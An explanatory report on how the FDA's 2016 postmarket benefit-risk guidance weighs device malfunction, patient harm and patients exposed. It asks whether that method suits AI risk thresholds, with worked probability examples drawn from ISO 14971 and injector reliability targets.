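# How the FDA weighs device malfunction, patient harm and number of patients exposed, and whether the method can be applied to AI

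## How the United States regulates medical devices, and where the three factors come from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices sold in the United States, from tongue depressors to pacemakers. When a device already on sale turns out to be faulty or dangerous, the agency has to judge how serious the problem is before it decides what to do. The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) lists the considerations behind that judgment. One of them, the "likelihood of risk", has three components: how likely the device is to have problems, how likely a patient is to be harmed, and how many patients are exposed.

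In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cite these three factors among the methods from which AI developers and regulators might learn. However, they place the factors at the wrong stage of a device's life, and understanding the mistake requires some knowledge of how devices are regulated.

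### Devices, classes and routes to market

US law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. The definition, given in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, covers instruments, machines, implants, test reagents and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Products that work mainly by chemical action or through metabolism are not devices, and are usually drugs. Software can be a device without any hardware, so a program sold to find tumours in scans counts as one.

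The range of software that the FDA regulates can change, though. In January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about patients. Stowe (2026), in *Regulatory must reads*, a commentary for the testing company Eurofins, judges that the update significantly narrowed that range. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and was not built for one stated use, does not fit easily into any definition based on intended use.

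Congress set up the current system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes according to how much control they need to be safe and effective. The shares in the table are the FDA's figures.

| Class | Risk | Examples | Share of devices | Controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | Elastic bandages, bedpans | 47% | General | Mostly exempt from premarket review |
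| II | Moderate | Powered wheelchairs, some pregnancy tests | 43% | General and special | 510(k) |
| III | Highest | Implantable pacemakers, breast implants | 10% | General, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval |

General controls apply to every device unless a regulation exempts it. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists factory registration, good manufacturing practice and adverse event reports among them. Special controls apply to particular types of Class II device. Typical examples are performance standards and patient registries.

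Most Class II devices reach the market through premarket notification, known as 510(k) after the section of the statute that requires it. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this standard as comparative. The process still requires extensive documentation, and the average submission is now more than 1,000 pages long, over twice its length in 2009.

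If a new device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can file what the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* calls a De Novo classification request. Once the agency grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later products. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product, and the application includes clinical data.

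All three routes are based on the same legal standard, "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh any probable risks, provided that people use it as intended and with adequate directions and warnings. This definition sets no maximum rate of injury, so a life-saving implant can pass with a complication rate that would be too high for a cosmetic one. Under the same regulation, isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions cannot establish that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

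If a manufacturer needs clinical data before it may sell a device, an investigational device exemption (IDE) lets it test the device on patients. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, a study of a device that poses significant risk needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee of medical experts and lay people that protects the study's participants. Other device studies need only the board's approval. An IDE also confines the device to the study sites named in the application, so the number of people exposed in a trial is small and roughly known beforehand.

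### After a device goes on sale

Premarket review is the FDA's examination of a device before a company may sell it, and regulation after that point is called postmarket. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA when the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death or serious injury, and must also report certain malfunctions. FDA staff inspect factories, and the statute lets the agency ban a device or order a recall, which is the correction or removal of a product already distributed. A recalled product can stay on the market if a new warning label or a software fix is enough to correct the problem.

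Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to show that it should be allowed on the market, and if the FDA refuses, patients still have whatever treatment they had before. Once the device is on sale, patients and surgeons may depend on it, so withdrawing it can hurt them too.

The FDA does use what it learns about devices after they go on sale to inform premarket review. Since 1976 it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012, and it can move a whole type of device into Class III when new safety information warrants it. But premarket and postmarket decisions have separate procedures and guidance documents, and the three factors come from the postmarket side.

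### The December 2016 guidance

Mullen (2016), in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Describing Benefit-Risk Factors Taken Into Account*, calls it "an open secret" that every device company will probably have a product that violates the law at some point. In most cases the FDA does not force the product off the market. It does not know of every violation, and it lacks the resources to pursue all the ones it knows of. More important, in Mullen's view, removing the product would often be worse for patients and doctors than leaving it in use. Companies did not always know that the agency had this discretion or how to argue for it. To Mullen's knowledge, the FDA's June 2016 draft guidance was the first comprehensive list of the factors behind these decisions.

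The agency's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which oversees most devices, issued the final version of the guidance on 27 December 2016. Its stated purpose is to clarify which benefits and risks the FDA may consider in "prioritizing resources for compliance and enforcement efforts". The guidance is non-binding and creates no legal rights. Companies may take another approach that satisfies the law, and the FDA can still act against violations.

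Likelihood of risk is one of many factors the FDA considers. The other risk factors include the severity of harm, which the FDA assesses separately; the number of nonconforming devices on the market (those that fail a specified requirement); how long patients are exposed; and patients' tolerance of risk. The FDA weighs the risk factors against seven benefit factors. It also considers other factors, such as scientific uncertainty and the manufacturer's compliance history.

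The FDA offers no formula for combining the factors and sets no number at which it must act. It reserves the right to weight them differently from one decision to the next. It generally expects to be more lenient when the benefit is high and the risk low, and stricter when the benefit is low and the risk high. Mullen complained that the draft did not specify how far benefits must outweigh risks, or how sure the agency must be of either, before it would refrain from enforcement. Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues final guidance on benefit-risk factors to consider* (2017), a client alert from an international law firm, describes the final text as "largely consistent" with the draft. The final text does not specify these thresholds either, but it includes nine pages of illustrative cases, with a warning that they do not predict future decisions.

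Under the guidance's scope section, the FDA may consider the factors when it deals with a device shortage, evaluates a recall, or chooses how to respond to violations that its inspectors have found. Manufacturers may use them too, for instance in deciding whether to withdraw a product. The guidance does not cover decisions on 510(k) notifications, De Novo requests, PMA applications, IDE applications or humanitarian device exemptions (a route for rare diseases).

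The benefit-risk factors apply to premarket review in only one narrow case. Before approving a PMA, the FDA may inspect the factory, and if the inspectors find problems with its quality system, the company can petition for a variance from the quality rules. The FDA may weigh the factors when it answers that petition, but it does not use them to decide whether to approve the device itself.

Specialists have treated the document accordingly. Ann Ferriter, a director in the device center's Office of Compliance, presented the FDA's (2017) webinar on it. Gadiock and Ravitz shorten its title to "Postmarket Benefit-Risk Guidance" in *Capturing Postmarket Benefits in Device Compliance and Enforcement*.

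### How the factors reached AI policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Keeping that promise requires a way to estimate risk. Raman and colleagues, writing for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, describe risk in terms of likelihood and severity and find no clear consensus on how to assess either for AI. The companies' frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. Using capability as a proxy for risk avoids the uncertainties of estimating likelihood.

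The Berkeley authors therefore looked to industries with longer experience of managing risk, including aviation, nuclear energy, chemical manufacturing and healthcare. They discuss the FDA in one sentence, where they write that the agency "extrapolates" the likelihood of device malfunction, the likelihood of patient harm and the total number of patients exposed, in order to inform evaluations of manufacturers' safety compliance "during clinical trials".

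They cite the source only as a 2016 FDA document, and the FDA issued benefit-risk guidance for both premarket and postmarket decisions that year. The wording strongly suggests that they mean the postmarket guidance, issued in December, which lists the same three items in the same order. The current premarket guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), uses the share of intended patients whom the FDA would expect to suffer a harmful event, rather than the number exposed. That share does not depend on how many people use the device.

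The Berkeley sentence is right about the three factors and their connection to compliance. But "extrapolates" is too strong because it suggests an established calculation. The FDA writes only that likelihood of risk "considers" the three factors, and it invites manufacturers who want to supply data and calculations to ask it what would be relevant.

"During clinical trials" is the more serious error, and the guidance does not support it. The guidance excludes IDE applications, through which the FDA decides whether a trial of a significant-risk device may begin, and the FDA issued separate benefit-risk guidance for them on 13 January 2017. The December 2016 document mentions clinical studies as one of several sources of information about a device's risks, alongside incident reports and inspection reports. It would be accurate to say that the FDA may consider the three factors, together with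 many others, when it decides how to respond to a problem with a device, usually one already on sale.

This matters because the Berkeley paper argues for policies that prevent intolerable harm before it occurs, rather than safeguards that follow it. If the FDA used the three factors to decide whether a trial could go ahead, they would be a direct precedent for judging an AI model before release. An enforcement method is a weaker precedent because it normally starts from a product in use, with a problem already identified and at least a rough count of the people who have the device.

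The FDA wrote the 2016 guidance partly to harmonize enforcement with its premarket frameworks, and it acknowledges that manufacturers and FDA staff may consider the risk factors early in a device's life and reassess them later. This makes it reasonable to ask whether the factors could work before release, but it is not evidence that the FDA uses them at that stage.

The Berkeley argument doesn't depend much on the FDA either. Raman and colleagues also discuss fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes), graded scales of harm, and probabilistic risk assessment, which maps how likely harms are against how severe they would be. They are "not yet confident in recommending any singular framework" for regulators and developers to rely on alone.

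### Whether the guidance is still current

The FDA's December 2016 guidance is nearly ten years old. The consulting firm Innolitics labels its online transcript of the guidance "OBSOLETE" and names the 2019 premarket guidance as the replacement.

This looks like a mix-up between two documents with similar titles. The 2019 guidance covers PMA applications and De Novo requests, and the FDA files it under a different docket number. It updated a premarket guidance from August 2016, according to Hogan Lovells' *Uncertainty remains* (2019). The FDA also wrote in the December 2016 enforcement guidance that it meant that document to complement the premarket guidance, so a new edition of the premarket guidance would not replace it.

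The FDA's own listing is better evidence, and in August 2026 it still marked the December 2016 guidance as final. That status could change. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* records that in fiscal year 2025 the device center received comments on guidances from 2015, 2005, 1995 and 1985, and withdrew two that no longer reflected its thinking. If that pattern holds, guidances from 2016 would come up for comment in fiscal year 2026.

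For now, the framework also seems to play a part in inspections. The FDA switched to a new inspection program for device manufacturers on 2 February 2026, and a May 2026 copy of what appears to be that program lists the FDA's benefit-risk framework for enforcement under "key compliance documents". *FDA inspections under QMSR*, a guide to the program from the software vendor Greenlight Guru, names benefit-risk as one of the program's two major themes.

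A new quality regulation, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on the same day. The guidance predates this regulation and takes some definitions, including that of "nonconformity", from the older rules, but its account of likelihood of risk does not depend on those definitions.

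## What the three factors mean and how they combine

In one sentence of its 2016 guidance, the FDA describes likelihood of risk as concerning "the potential number of patients at risk of experiencing harm", and then lists the three factors. This description is closer to a count of patients than to the probability that the name suggests. On this measure, a fault that injures one patient in a thousand matters more when a million people have the device than when a hundred do.

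Appendix C of the guidance, an optional worksheet for FDA staff and manufacturers, provides more detail. It contains seven questions about the current likelihood of risk. The FDA does not sort the questions by factor, but it is fairly easy to do so.

| Factor | Questions in the FDA's worksheet |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of device problems | How often does this specific failure or defect occur? Has the failure rate risen? Has the mean time between failures fallen? How many devices will probably have a problem? |
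| Likelihood of patient harm | What proportion of patients treated with or diagnosed by the nonconforming device suffers harm? |
| Number of patients exposed | How many patients had nonconforming devices? How many had a device from a noncompliant manufacturer? |

An eighth question is how often the manufacturer expected this failure when it designed and tested the device. The answer provides a baseline, because engineers can anticipate a failure and still be surprised by how often it happens. Ferriter (2017), in *Final Guidance*, cut the list to one question per factor for the FDA's webinar and put all three under the heading "What is the likelihood of harm?" The agency seems to treat that phrase and "likelihood of risk" as equivalent.

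### What counts as a problem, a harm and an exposure

The guidance does not define "problem", but the FDA does define two narrower terms. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or otherwise perform as intended. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a specified requirement, and it need not be a defect. For example, a sound implant with the wrong label is nonconforming, and it can hurt a patient by delaying surgery. A device can also malfunction by falling short of a specification while working well enough for the patient who has it. The likelihood of device problems therefore depends on which of these events an analyst counts.

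The new quality regulation also slightly widens the definition of nonconformity. A requirement can now be an expectation that is "generally implied" as well as a written one, according to JD Supra's *Harmony and Me*, a legal commentary. The practical difference is probably small, since the FDA's FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation*, describes the old and new rules as substantially similar.

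Harm includes indirect harm. In one of the FDA's illustrative cases, a pregnancy test gives too many false positives. Some clinics use such tests to rule out pregnancy before they start certain drugs or procedures, so a false positive can delay treatment that a patient needs. The likelihood of harm also depends on how severe a harm must be to count. For example, a fault may cause minor bleeding in most patients but death in almost none.

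The FDA measures exposure by the number of patients and treats the number of nonconforming devices on the market as a separate factor. The two numbers can differ greatly, because one scanner may serve thousands of patients and one patient may use hundreds of test strips. The patient count also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the exposed population. The manufacturer of the pregnancy test traced the fault to specific lots, so the exposed population was the people who used those lots, not everyone who bought the brand. The worksheet's question about noncompliant manufacturers covers a much wider population, including patients whose own device may have nothing wrong with it.

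Past exposure also differs from future exposure. When the FDA assesses the health risk behind a possible recall, it intends to consider how much of the product remains unused. Patients who have already used a faulty test provide evidence about the size of the risk, but removing the remaining stock protects only the people who would otherwise have used it.

The FDA does not multiply the three factors together or give any other formula for combining them. It says only that all the risk factors, when relevant, "should be considered in aggregate". For the likelihood of *benefit*, it suggests dividing the number of patients treated effectively by the total number treated. It offers no equivalent calculation for the likelihood of risk, which its illustrative cases usually describe with a word such as "low". In one case, about an aesthetic device whose manufacturer had a backlog of unexamined complaints,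 the FDA could not determine the likelihood.

### Multiplying the factors

Anyone who wants a number will probably try the obvious reconstruction:

**Expected number harmed = number exposed × probability of malfunction × probability of harm given a malfunction**

Suppose 10,000 patients have a nonconforming device (the figures are invented). If 2% of the devices malfunction, 200 patients are affected, and if 5% of those patients are harmed, the expected number harmed is 10. The multiplication is valid if each probability applies to the patients remaining after the previous step. The 5% must therefore describe patients whose device malfunctioned, in the population that uses it. A figure from healthy volunteers would be wrong for frail patients.

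The units are the easiest thing to get wrong. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* says that the probability of harm can be per use, per procedure, per device, per hour of use or within a population, and that the choice can depend on the type of device. Suppose 100,000 patients each use a home glucose meter four times a day, and the meters give a false reading once in 10,000 tests. Over a year the patients take 146 million tests and get 14,600 false readings, spread over about 13,600 patients because some get more than one. Multiplying the number of patients by the malfunction rate gives only 10 false readings, which would be right if each patient took a single test.

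The FDA's worksheet mixes units. Mean time between failures is a rate over time, the number of devices expected to have a problem is a count, and the proportion of patients harmed is a rate per patient. Each is worth asking about, but they can't be multiplied together without conversion.

The question about patient harm can lead to a less obvious error. The FDA asks what proportion of patients treated with the nonconforming device suffers harm, and most of those patients may never experience a malfunction. In the invented example, 10 of the 10,000 patients suffer harm, or 0.1%. An analyst who used that figure as the probability of harm given a malfunction would multiply it by the 2% malfunction rate and the 10,000 patients, and expect only 0.2 patients to be harmed. That result is too small by a factor of fifty, because the 0.1% already accounts for how rarely the devices malfunction.

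The way to avoid this is to match the probability to the starting group. If the 10,000 nonconforming devices are a tenth of all those in use, three calculations give the same answer:

| Starting group | Number of patients | Multiply by | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated with the product | 100,000 | 10% nonconforming × 2% malfunctioning × 5% harmed | 10 |
| Patients with a nonconforming device | 10,000 | 0.1% harmed | 10 |
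| Patients whose device malfunctioned | 200 | 5% harmed | 10 |

Multiplying the three factors, even with correct values, gives only the average number of patients harmed. If 10,000 devices each have an independent 2% chance of malfunctioning, close to 200 will malfunction. If instead there is a 2% chance that one design error disables all 10,000, the average is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. If 5% of malfunctions harm a patient, the expected number harmed is 10 in both cases, but in the second it reflects a 2% chance of about 500 injuries. The FDA addresses this difference under a separate factor, failure mode, where it contrasts a loose connection caused by bad soldering with a wiring design error that affects every device.

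### Harm without a malfunction

The formula also leaves out every patient harmed by a device that works as intended. The FDA states plainly that hazards can occur "both when a device functions normally and if it malfunctions", and that all devices carry some anticipated risk. Including those patients requires another term:

**Expected number harmed = number exposed × [(probability of malfunction × probability of harm given a malfunction) + (probability of no malfunction × probability of harm in normal operation)]**

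Suppose that normal operation harms one patient in a thousand. Of the 10,000 patients in the example, 9,800 have working devices, and about 10 of them suffer harm anyway. The total harmed is then about 20, and the simpler formula leaves out half of those patients.

Which total matters depends on the decision. If every device had worked, about 10 of the 10,000 patients would still have suffered harm, so the malfunctions account for roughly 10 of the 20 harms. In the guidance, the FDA calls the extra risk that a nonconformity or violation presents "additional risk," and this is the natural figure to use when deciding whether to recall a faulty batch. The full 20 is the relevant number for deciding whether the product is acceptable at all.

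Another of the FDA's cases involves a radiation therapy device that is less accurate in use than premarket tests suggested, and more likely than other treatments to damage healthy tissue in some patients. The manufacturer concludes that the inaccuracy is inherent to the technology rather than caused by this device's design or manufacture, so there is no faulty batch. The added risk falls on an identifiable subgroup. An average across all patients would understate the risk to that subgroup and overstate it for everyone else, so the calculation has to treat the groups separately and add the results.

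Engineers working on driverless cars have faced the same gap. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 traces hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that the design did not intend. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that this implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that are dangerous because the engineers' specification was incomplete or because the technology has limits, such as sensors with a finite range.

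Koopman and Widen collect incidents that fit this description. One manufacturer had to recall a driving automation system that it had deliberately programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In San Francisco, the fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders. Often such a car has not crashed or moved dangerously. It may have stopped to avoid a crash in a situation it could not handle, and ended up in the way of a fire engine. Nobody has definitively linked these incidents to an injury, but they delayed crews responding to emergencies. For AI systems like these, the expected number of people harmed would not be zero even if the malfunction rate were, so an assessment that considered only malfunctions would miss that risk.

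### How ISO 14971 divides the probability

Device manufacturers have a standard method for estimating risk that handles normal operation better than the product formula does. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.

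These definitions describe a chain. The electricity inside a heart monitor is a hazard. If the insulation wears through and a patient touches the bare wire, the patient is in a hazardous situation. The shock may or may not cause an injury. The probability that the hazardous situation arises is P1, the probability that it then leads to harm is P2, and the overall probability of harm is:

**P = P1 × P2**

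Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes two common mistakes in applying this. Some analysts consider only engineering faults, although a fault harms nobody unless someone is exposed to a hazard. Others assume that a hazardous situation always leads to harm, which sets P2 at 100%.

P1 resembles the probability of malfunction, and P2 resembles the probability of harm given a malfunction, but they are not the same. If the monitor's insulation fails in a storeroom, the monitor has malfunctioned but no hazardous situation has arisen. A hazardous situation can also arise without a malfunction. For example, radiation therapy exposes the patient to radiation every time it works, and reddened skin is a known after-effect. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, explains that manufacturers therefore have to consider a device both in its normal condition and with a fault.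 The FDA teaches the same approach under its new quality regulation. In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of training slides from the agency, Wilbon uses ISO's definition of risk and describes a risk analysis report as covering "normal and fault conditions".

One device usually has many such chains. A single hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation can lead to harms of different severity. Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to estimate these as separate risks, not just the worst case, since a milder harm may be so much more probable that it poses the greater risk. They then have to consider all the remaining risks together, because several small ones can add up to a large one. The FDA's worksheet, by contrast, is about "this specific failure mode or defect". That is reasonable for an agency responding to a known fault, but a number calculated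 from the worksheet describes one fault and not the whole device.

The most important difference for this report is exposure. ISO's definition of risk does not include the number of patients as a separate factor. A manufacturer may choose to state a probability within a population, but a probability per use or per device stays the same whether the company sells a hundred devices or a million. The FDA's "likelihood of risk" is meant to reflect that difference in numbers. ISO also includes severity in risk, while the FDA lists it separately. The phrase "likelihood of risk" sounds odd to anyone trained on the ISO standard because the standard's definition of risk already includes likelihood.

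Appendix A of the guidance says that the FDA's language is "not completely harmonized" with ISO 14971. The FDA still recognizes the standard, and a manufacturer's work under it may serve as an input to the agency's benefit-risk assessments. A company that had estimated P1 and P2 for a fault could therefore give both to the FDA, which would still have to factor in the number of patients exposed and weigh the result. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify what level is acceptable either.

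Splitting the probability is also optional. van Vroonhoven calls it helpful but not mandatory. Dan O'Leary goes further in *Probability of Occurrence*, a thread on a forum for regulatory professionals, writing that "There are no circumstances in which you should use P1 and P2." O'Leary argues that the diagram in the standard is a teaching aid, placed in an annex that creates no requirements, and that it runs into difficulties in practice. Bills (2023), replying to O'Leary, advises using risk tools within their limitations. O'Leary's position seems too strong, but the objection has some force when data are scarce, as the FDA's implant example shows.

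### The implant example in numbers

The first example in the guidance is a coated implant that reduces blood clots by more than 80%. In the first few months of wide commercial use, surgeons implanted 3,000 of them, and the manufacturer received three complaints of a malfunction. The patients lost blood during these events, but none was seriously injured. The FDA concluded that the likelihood of the risk "appears low" and agreed to leave the implant on the market with a supplement to its labelling. It showed no calculation, but the figures give a rate of one complaint per 1,000 implants.

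Three malfunctions in 3,000 implants is an observed rate of 0.1%, but with so few events the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper bound is about 0.26%. If the true rate were that high, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer malfunctions.

The count of serious injuries is zero, but this does not prove that there is no risk. If the probability of an injury is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 3,000 implants with no serious injuries, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

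The data hardly constrain the probability of serious injury *given a malfunction*, because only three malfunctions have occurred. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 100%, which is useless, so an exact calculation is needed. If each malfunction had a 63% chance of causing a serious injury, all three patients would escape serious injury about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so the upper bound is 63%.

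| Probability | Observed | Best estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, per implant | 3 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Serious injury, given a malfunction | 0 in 3 | 0% | 63% |
| Serious injury from the malfunction, per implant | 0 in 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

The direct bound of 0.1% puts the ceiling on serious injuries among the next 100,000 patients at 100. Multiplying the two separate bounds instead gives 0.26% × 63%, or about 0.16%, which puts the ceiling at roughly 160. This second ceiling is less secure than the first, because two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence may both hold with only about 90% confidence. Restoring the overall confidence to 95% requires raising the bounds to about 0.29% and 71%, which raises the ceiling to a little over 200.

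The direct bound does better because it assumes only one piece of luck. The true risk would be as high as the chained bound only if the manufacturer had been lucky twice, first in seeing as few as three malfunctions and then in none of the three causing a serious injury. Being lucky twice is much less likely than being lucky once, so multiplying two pessimistic figures exaggerates the risk, especially when one of them is based on only a few events. This is a weakness of the three-factor approach for rare faults, since a factor that is listed separately may have almost no data behind it.

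The chained ceiling could instead be far below the direct one. Suppose the manufacturer had records of 300 similar malfunctions in an earlier model, none of which caused a serious injury. The upper bound on the probability of injury given a malfunction would fall to 1%, and the chained ceiling to about 3 patients in 100,000. Splitting the probability also helps when a remedy changes only one part of it. The FDA considered how surgeons could deal with this malfunction during the operation. Better handling would make injury after a malfunction less likely without making malfunctions rarer. The direct bound cannot reflect that improvement because it comes from patients already treated.

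The result depends heavily on which harm is counted. If blood loss counts, and it occurred in all three events, the best estimate for 100,000 patients is 100 cases, with an upper bound of about 260. For serious injury, the best estimate is zero. The upper bound also depends on how many patients are exposed. Removing the implant would have cancelled hundreds of operations, and for 500 patients the direct bound is an average of 0.5 serious injuries.

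The 95% confidence level is also a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for zero events that works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the exact calculation raises the direct ceiling from 100 patients in 100,000 to about 153.

More use of the implant would narrow the range. The FDA notes that the implant's clinical trial had 300 patients, and a trial of that size has about a 74% chance of missing a malfunction that occurs once in a thousand implants. After 30,000 implants with no serious injury, the direct ceiling on the rate of serious injury would fall to 10 in 100,000. The FDA expects uncertainty about the rate to shrink with use, but only if the manufacturer accurately tracks adverse events and the number of implants.

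That condition applies to every figure above. The direct and chained bounds both assume that surgeons reported every malfunction and every serious injury, and that any injury would have appeared within the first few months. They also cover only injuries from this malfunction, because the FDA gives no count of serious injuries among patients whose implants worked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article about drugs, notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to say how common a side effect is. It accepts the rule of three for effects that did not appear in trials, but warns that the rule can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. The figure of 100 patients in 100,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. If half of all serious injuries go unreported, the upper bound doubles to 200.

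## Likelihood of malfunction in hardware, software and AI models

The likelihood that a device will have problems is easiest to estimate for a mechanical product that its manufacturer can test thousands of times. The FDA's 2016 guidance sets no target for this factor, but the agency's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) proposes one for products on which a patient's life may depend. These include autoinjectors and similar products that deliver drugs for emergencies such as allergic shock and opioid overdose. The document, which the FDA still lists as a draft, covers marketing applications and so applies to premarket review rather than enforcement.

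### A failure rate that engineers can test

The FDA defines reliability as the probability that an injector will work as intended for a given time under specified conditions. A person in allergic shock may have only one injector, and nobody can test a single-use injector beforehand. The agency therefore recommends a reliability of 99.999% for successful injection, with 95% confidence, which allows one failure in 100,000 attempts.

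Raman and colleagues cite this figure as an example of a sector-specific risk tolerance, but misstate it. They equate 99.99% reliability with one failure in 100,000, when it allows one in 10,000. They also call the FDA's figure a requirement, although the agency only recommends it and lets manufacturers propose alternatives.

The missing digit matters because the FDA considered and rejected the lower standard. The agency started from an example scale in ISO 14971, on which events at a rate of about 1 in 10,000 are "probable", those between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are "remote", and anything rarer is "improbable". In the FDA's experience, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably cause unacceptable numbers of adverse events and might lead to recalls. A rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would be safer still, but the agency did not require it for fear of delaying products or causing drug shortages.

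Proving such a low failure rate takes a great many tests. The calculation is the one that gave the upper bound for the implant with no serious injuries. If R is the reliability to be shown, the number of successful tests needed for 95% confidence is:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)**

| Reliability to be shown | Failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
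| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Raman and colleagues mention the 95% standard as a common threshold for validating healthcare products. Meeting the injector target instead requires about 5,000 times as many tests, and every test uses up an injector. A single failure during testing would raise the number of tests needed for the injector target to about 474,000.

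*Understanding Your Process Reliability*, a trade magazine article (Motruk and Blazei, 2021), reports that companies used to aim for 99.9% reliability, which they could check by counting passes and failures. The article calls the number of samples needed at 99.99% and above "entirely impractical". Instead of running 300,000 tests, engineers fire a small sample of injectors, record a quantity such as the length of the extended needle, and calculate a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of all the injectors the process makes.

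In Motruk and Blazei's example, the needle must extend between 17.0 and 20.0 mm. Suppose 60 injectors have an average needle length of 18.5 mm and a standard deviation of 0.19 mm (invented figures). For 60 injectors, 99.99% coverage and 95% confidence, the interval extends about 4.6 standard deviations either side of the average, from 17.6 to 19.4 mm. This is within the limits, so the manufacturer can claim 99.99% reliability for needle length after 60 tests instead of 29,956.

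The saving depends on assuming that needle lengths follow a bell curve even far from the average, where a sample of 60 contains no data. The calculation also works only for failures that show up as a measurement drifting towards a limit. If one injector in 20,000 leaves the factory without a spring, 60 measurements of needle length will almost certainly miss it.

According to Motruk and Blazei, the FDA wants 99.999% reliability for the injector as a whole, but for most applications it accepts 99.99% for each of the main performance requirements, which are activation force, needle length, volume delivered and time taken. Meeting all four at 99.99% guarantees only about 99.96% reliability for the whole injector, or one failure in 2,500, so the manufacturer needs further evidence to support the overall target.

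Much of that evidence comes from a fault tree, which starts from "failure to successfully inject" and works down to individual parts. The FDA asks for probability data on each of the lowest-level events. The tree can also account for inspection, since a defective part reaches a patient only if the factory makes it and inspection misses it. If one part in 1,000 is defective and inspection misses one defect in 100, the combined rate is one in 100,000. Multiplying the rates assumes that the two events are independent, and the FDA tells manufacturers to check for common causes. For example, a worn mould might produce the kind of crack that the inspection camera often misses.

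The resulting number applies only under stated conditions. Before testing, manufacturers should expose the injectors to the shipping, ageing, drops, vibration and extreme temperatures they are likely to undergo in use. The analysis leaves out human factors, so the one in 100,000 does not include failures caused by a patient holding the injector the wrong way round. The likelihood that something will go wrong is therefore higher than the likelihood of malfunction, even for a simple product.

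The target has also caused problems. Motruk and Blazei write that the FDA applied it to some injectors already on the market, and that companies had to re-engineer products designed for a lower standard. In some cases this led to shortages of critical therapies, which the FDA had hoped to avoid by not asking for one in a million.

### Why the FDA often assumes that software will fail

Hardware failures are often random, as when one injector has a weak spring and others of the same model do not. A programming error is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Suppose that an infusion pump miscalculates the dose if a nurse changes the flow rate at exactly midnight. A ward that often adjusts pumps at midnight will see the fault regularly, and another ward may never see it. The failure rate therefore depends on how people use the pump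 as well as on the pump itself. Until someone finds the error, nobody knows which conditions trigger it, so nobody can estimate the failure rate by counting how often those conditions occur.

The FDA has long been sceptical of software failure rates for this reason. In guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA (1999) wrote that calculating risk from them is "generally not justified" and that the severity of harm is a better basis for managing safety. The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) also told manufacturers to assume that the failure would occur and to estimate the risk from the severity of the result.

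The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced the 2005 document, is less absolute. The agency writes in a footnote that the probability of a software failure is often difficult to estimate, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong safety measures. "In some instances," the FDA adds, it may be wiser to identify the failures that could create a hazardous situation than to estimate their likelihood, and the manufacturer should then set the probability of failure to 1.

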